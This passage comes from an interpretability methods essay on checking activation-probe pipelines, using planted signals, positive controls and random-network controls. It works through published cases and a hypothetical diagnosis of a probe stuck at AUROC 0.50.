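Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after deleting the part that the first probe used. In 58 of 60 runs of small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, as the vector (y, y), and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a second probe can read y perfectly. A small drop in task performance after the deletion therefore does not show that the model can perform the task without y.

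For a stronger test, Jiang deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time. In one task, a pretrained Mamba-130M had to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even. The model lost only 0.02% of its accuracy after a single direction was deleted. After up to 256 deletions, it lost 89% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 1.3% for the same number of random directions.

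This is a published case in which an apparent null result was reversed, though the null came from the intervention rather than the recording. The evidence is limited, because probes on the pretrained models usually still scored above chance even after 256 deletions, and results varied widely between training runs. For the small networks, the paper also reports single-direction results on this task that seem inconsistent, with accuracy losses of at most 4.9% in one place and of 19% and 32% in another. Even so, retraining the probe after a deletion takes little work and would expose this problem.

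### Planted signals

To plant a signal, the researcher picks half of the prompts at random and adds a known vector v to their residual streams while the network runs. Each prompt's label is whether it received v. If the addition shifts the activations by δ standard deviations along v, then projecting the stored activations onto v should give an AUROC of Φ(δ / √2), or 0.92 for δ = 2. The projection needs no training, so a much lower AUROC points to a fault in the pipeline.

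The test covers only the steps after the researcher adds the vector v, so adding v to the saved file tests only the analysis. If the recording hook also adds v and uses the wrong token, it will add and read v at that same token, and the score will still be 0.92. Adding v with a separate hook that finds its own token position avoids this problem. The planted labels should also go through the same files and matching code as the real ones.

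A planted signal can also test for dropped decoding passes. Suppose a model generates seven tokens, and the researcher adds v to the output of block 20 only in the third pass, while forcing the model to produce the same tokens as before. Activations up to block 20 will not contain the signal in later passes, because only the blocks above it compute keys and values from the altered vector. A recorder at block 20 that keeps only the last pass will therefore score 0.5, while the vectors from the third pass should score 0.92.

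Training a probe on the planted labels shows how strong a signal has to be before the study can find it. For a simple probe that uses the difference between the two groups' averages, with n training examples per group and D equally noisy dimensions, the separation on new examples is about

d′ = δ² / √(δ² + 2D/n)

The term 2D/n comes from errors in estimating the averages. With n = 200 and D = 3,584, the width of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, a planted shift of 2 gives d′ ≈ 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.67. If the activations vary in only 40 dimensions, the AUROC is 0.91. The planted test measures how much these errors lower the AUROC without assuming a value for D.

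The planted vector should be about as large as the effect under study, since even a weak test would detect a very strong one. It should also appear at as many token positions as the real signal is likely to. A pipeline that detects the vector can find a linear shift of that size, but it may still miss a property stored in a more complicated form.

Ahmed and colleagues left out the backbone of LingBot-VLA, another robot model, because a linear probe recovered only 7 of 21 concepts from it. If a probe recovered a planted direction from the same recordings, a capture fault would be a less likely explanation for the low count.

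### Positive controls and random networks

A positive control looks for something that the network represents without outside help. Jin and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA's activations to identify successful runs. Averaging the accuracy on successes and failures, they obtained these results on four sets of tasks:

| Input to the probe | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 0.893 | 0.976 |
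| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.791 | 0.926 |
| Hidden activations or features replaced by the task's identity | 0.538 | 0.636 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.484 | 0.576 |

The recordings contain information about success, but the sparse autoencoder loses some of it. If a study using only the autoencoder's features failed to find a subtler property, the researchers would need to repeat the test on the hidden activations before concluding that the network doesn't represent that property.

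Ahmed and colleagues report a null result of this kind. At π0.5's first denoising step on the physical robot, no sparse autoencoder feature met their standard for naming a concept. Individual coordinates of the same activations met it for four concepts on each of two tasks, so the null result applies to the autoencoder's dictionary and not to the network.

A random-network control tests whether a result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon. The AI counterpart of the salmon is a network with the same design but random weights. If a probe scores 0.80 on both the trained and the random network, training does not explain the score. The probe may be using simple differences between the texts, or a leak such as padding that correlates with the label.

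The control cannot rule out a false null. A probe scores 0.5 on both networks if the hook captures nothing, but also if the extraction works and neither network represents the property. Shuffled labels and random directions have the same limitation, as the faulty OLMo-3 port showed.

The difference can be put in numbers. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of broken extraction, a null has a 0.78 probability of being correct. A score of 0.5 on a random network is expected whether or not the extraction works, so the probability stays at 0.78. Suppose instead that the researcher plants a signal which a working pipeline recovers 95% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. Recovering it cuts the risk of broken extraction to

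(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.013

and the null's probability of being correct rises to about 0.90. The 5% is an assumption, and it would be too low for a fault that affects the real signal but not the planted one.

A random network can still help test the extraction if the researcher looks for information that should be present even with random weights. Its activations depend on the words in the prompt, so a probe can usually identify the word at the recorded position. A score of 0.5 on that task would suggest the code is reading something else.

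### Faults that pass the checks

A successful positive control validates only the parts of the pipeline it uses. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a network that encodes images of a simple two-room arena and predicts how actions will change them. A planner uses these predictions to steer an agent to a goal. A linear probe could read the agent's position from the encodings with an R² (the share of variation it predicts) of 0.99, but the planning results from three training runs were worthless.

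Singh tested the planner in a 32-pixel debugging version of the arena. It looked almost the same as the real arena, but the network encoded its images very differently. Their encodings were 61.03 units from those of the matching real images, while the encodings of neighbouring real images were typically 2.43 units apart. In the correct environment, the distance between the encodings of matching images was 0.01. Singh's code now measures this distance before every evaluation and does not report a success rate if it exceeds 1.

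The training data was also faulty, because it gave the network only one of the actions taken during each block of five frames instead of all of them. The median error in the movement implied by that action was 25.59 units, about twice the typical movement of 13.3. The position probe could not detect either fault because it used the encoder on recorded images, without the planner or the actions. Both faults were in the data and evaluation code, not in the capture of activations.

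Another wrong result passed every check Singh had in place at the time. When Singh tested the model released by LeWorldModel's developers, the code supplied actions at the wrong scale, and the model reached the goal in 46.0% of runs. The images matched the training data, a comparison with random actions gave the same result as before, and the program finished normally. After Singh corrected the scale, the success rate rose to 84.0%.

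Singh found this fault by looking at individual runs. Successful runs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 21 for Singh's own model, and 22 of the 27 failures ended farther from the goal than they had started. These results suggested that the planner was overshooting because the model underestimated how far each action moved the agent.

Checks can themselves be faulty. Among the check failures that Singh investigated, more came from defects in the check than from defects in the training run. Switching off a failed check or rewriting the recording code before diagnosing the failure could therefore make matters worse.

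### Diagnosing a probe at AUROC 0.50

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether a model's activation at the last prompt token, after block 20, shows that the model is about to answer wrongly. The model has 28 blocks and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, and it answered 200 of 400 prompts wrongly. The researcher records the activations by running the prompts in 50 batches of eight, with padding on the right. A probe trained on these activations has an AUROC of 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.03.

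The hook fired the expected 50 times, according to its counter. The array has the expected 400 rows and 3,584 columns. All values are finite, and no two rows are identical. Two prompts with different questions but the same final formatting token give different vectors, so attention is carrying information from earlier in the prompt to the last token.

To check the stored activations independently, the researcher runs each prompt alone and reads `hidden_states[21]`, the output of block 20, at the last token. Only 50 of the 400 stored rows match. Each matching row belongs to the longest prompt in its batch, which suggests a padding error. The code had been reading index −1, so it stored activations from padding tokens for the other 350 prompts. After the researcher uses the attention mask to find the last real token, all 400 rows match.

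The retrained probe scores 0.52. The researcher has fixed a serious bug and the result has hardly changed, so they could easily stop here.

Writing each stored vector back into its own run leaves the logits unchanged, while writing in a vector from another prompt changes them. The code therefore reads and writes at the same site, and that site affects the output.

The researcher then plants a shift of two standard deviations in 200 randomly chosen prompts and adds the planted labels to the file that holds the real ones. Projecting the stored vectors onto the planted direction should give an AUROC of 0.92, but it gives 0.71, the score expected when half the rows are mismatched. The researcher finds that the label file has no row for prompt 201, which moved every later label up by one. Restoring the row raises the AUROC to 0.92.

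The probe for wrong answers now scores 0.51. As a positive control, the researcher uses the same vectors and matching code to train a probe to tell history questions from science questions, and it scores 0.97. Probes trained on weaker planted signals score 0.69 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.56 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

The 95% confidence interval for the real probe runs from about 0.45 to 0.57. The probe would very probably have detected a linear signal of one standard deviation at this token and block, but it could have missed a signal half that size. The researcher can report a null result with those limits. The model may still represent its upcoming error at another token or block, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.
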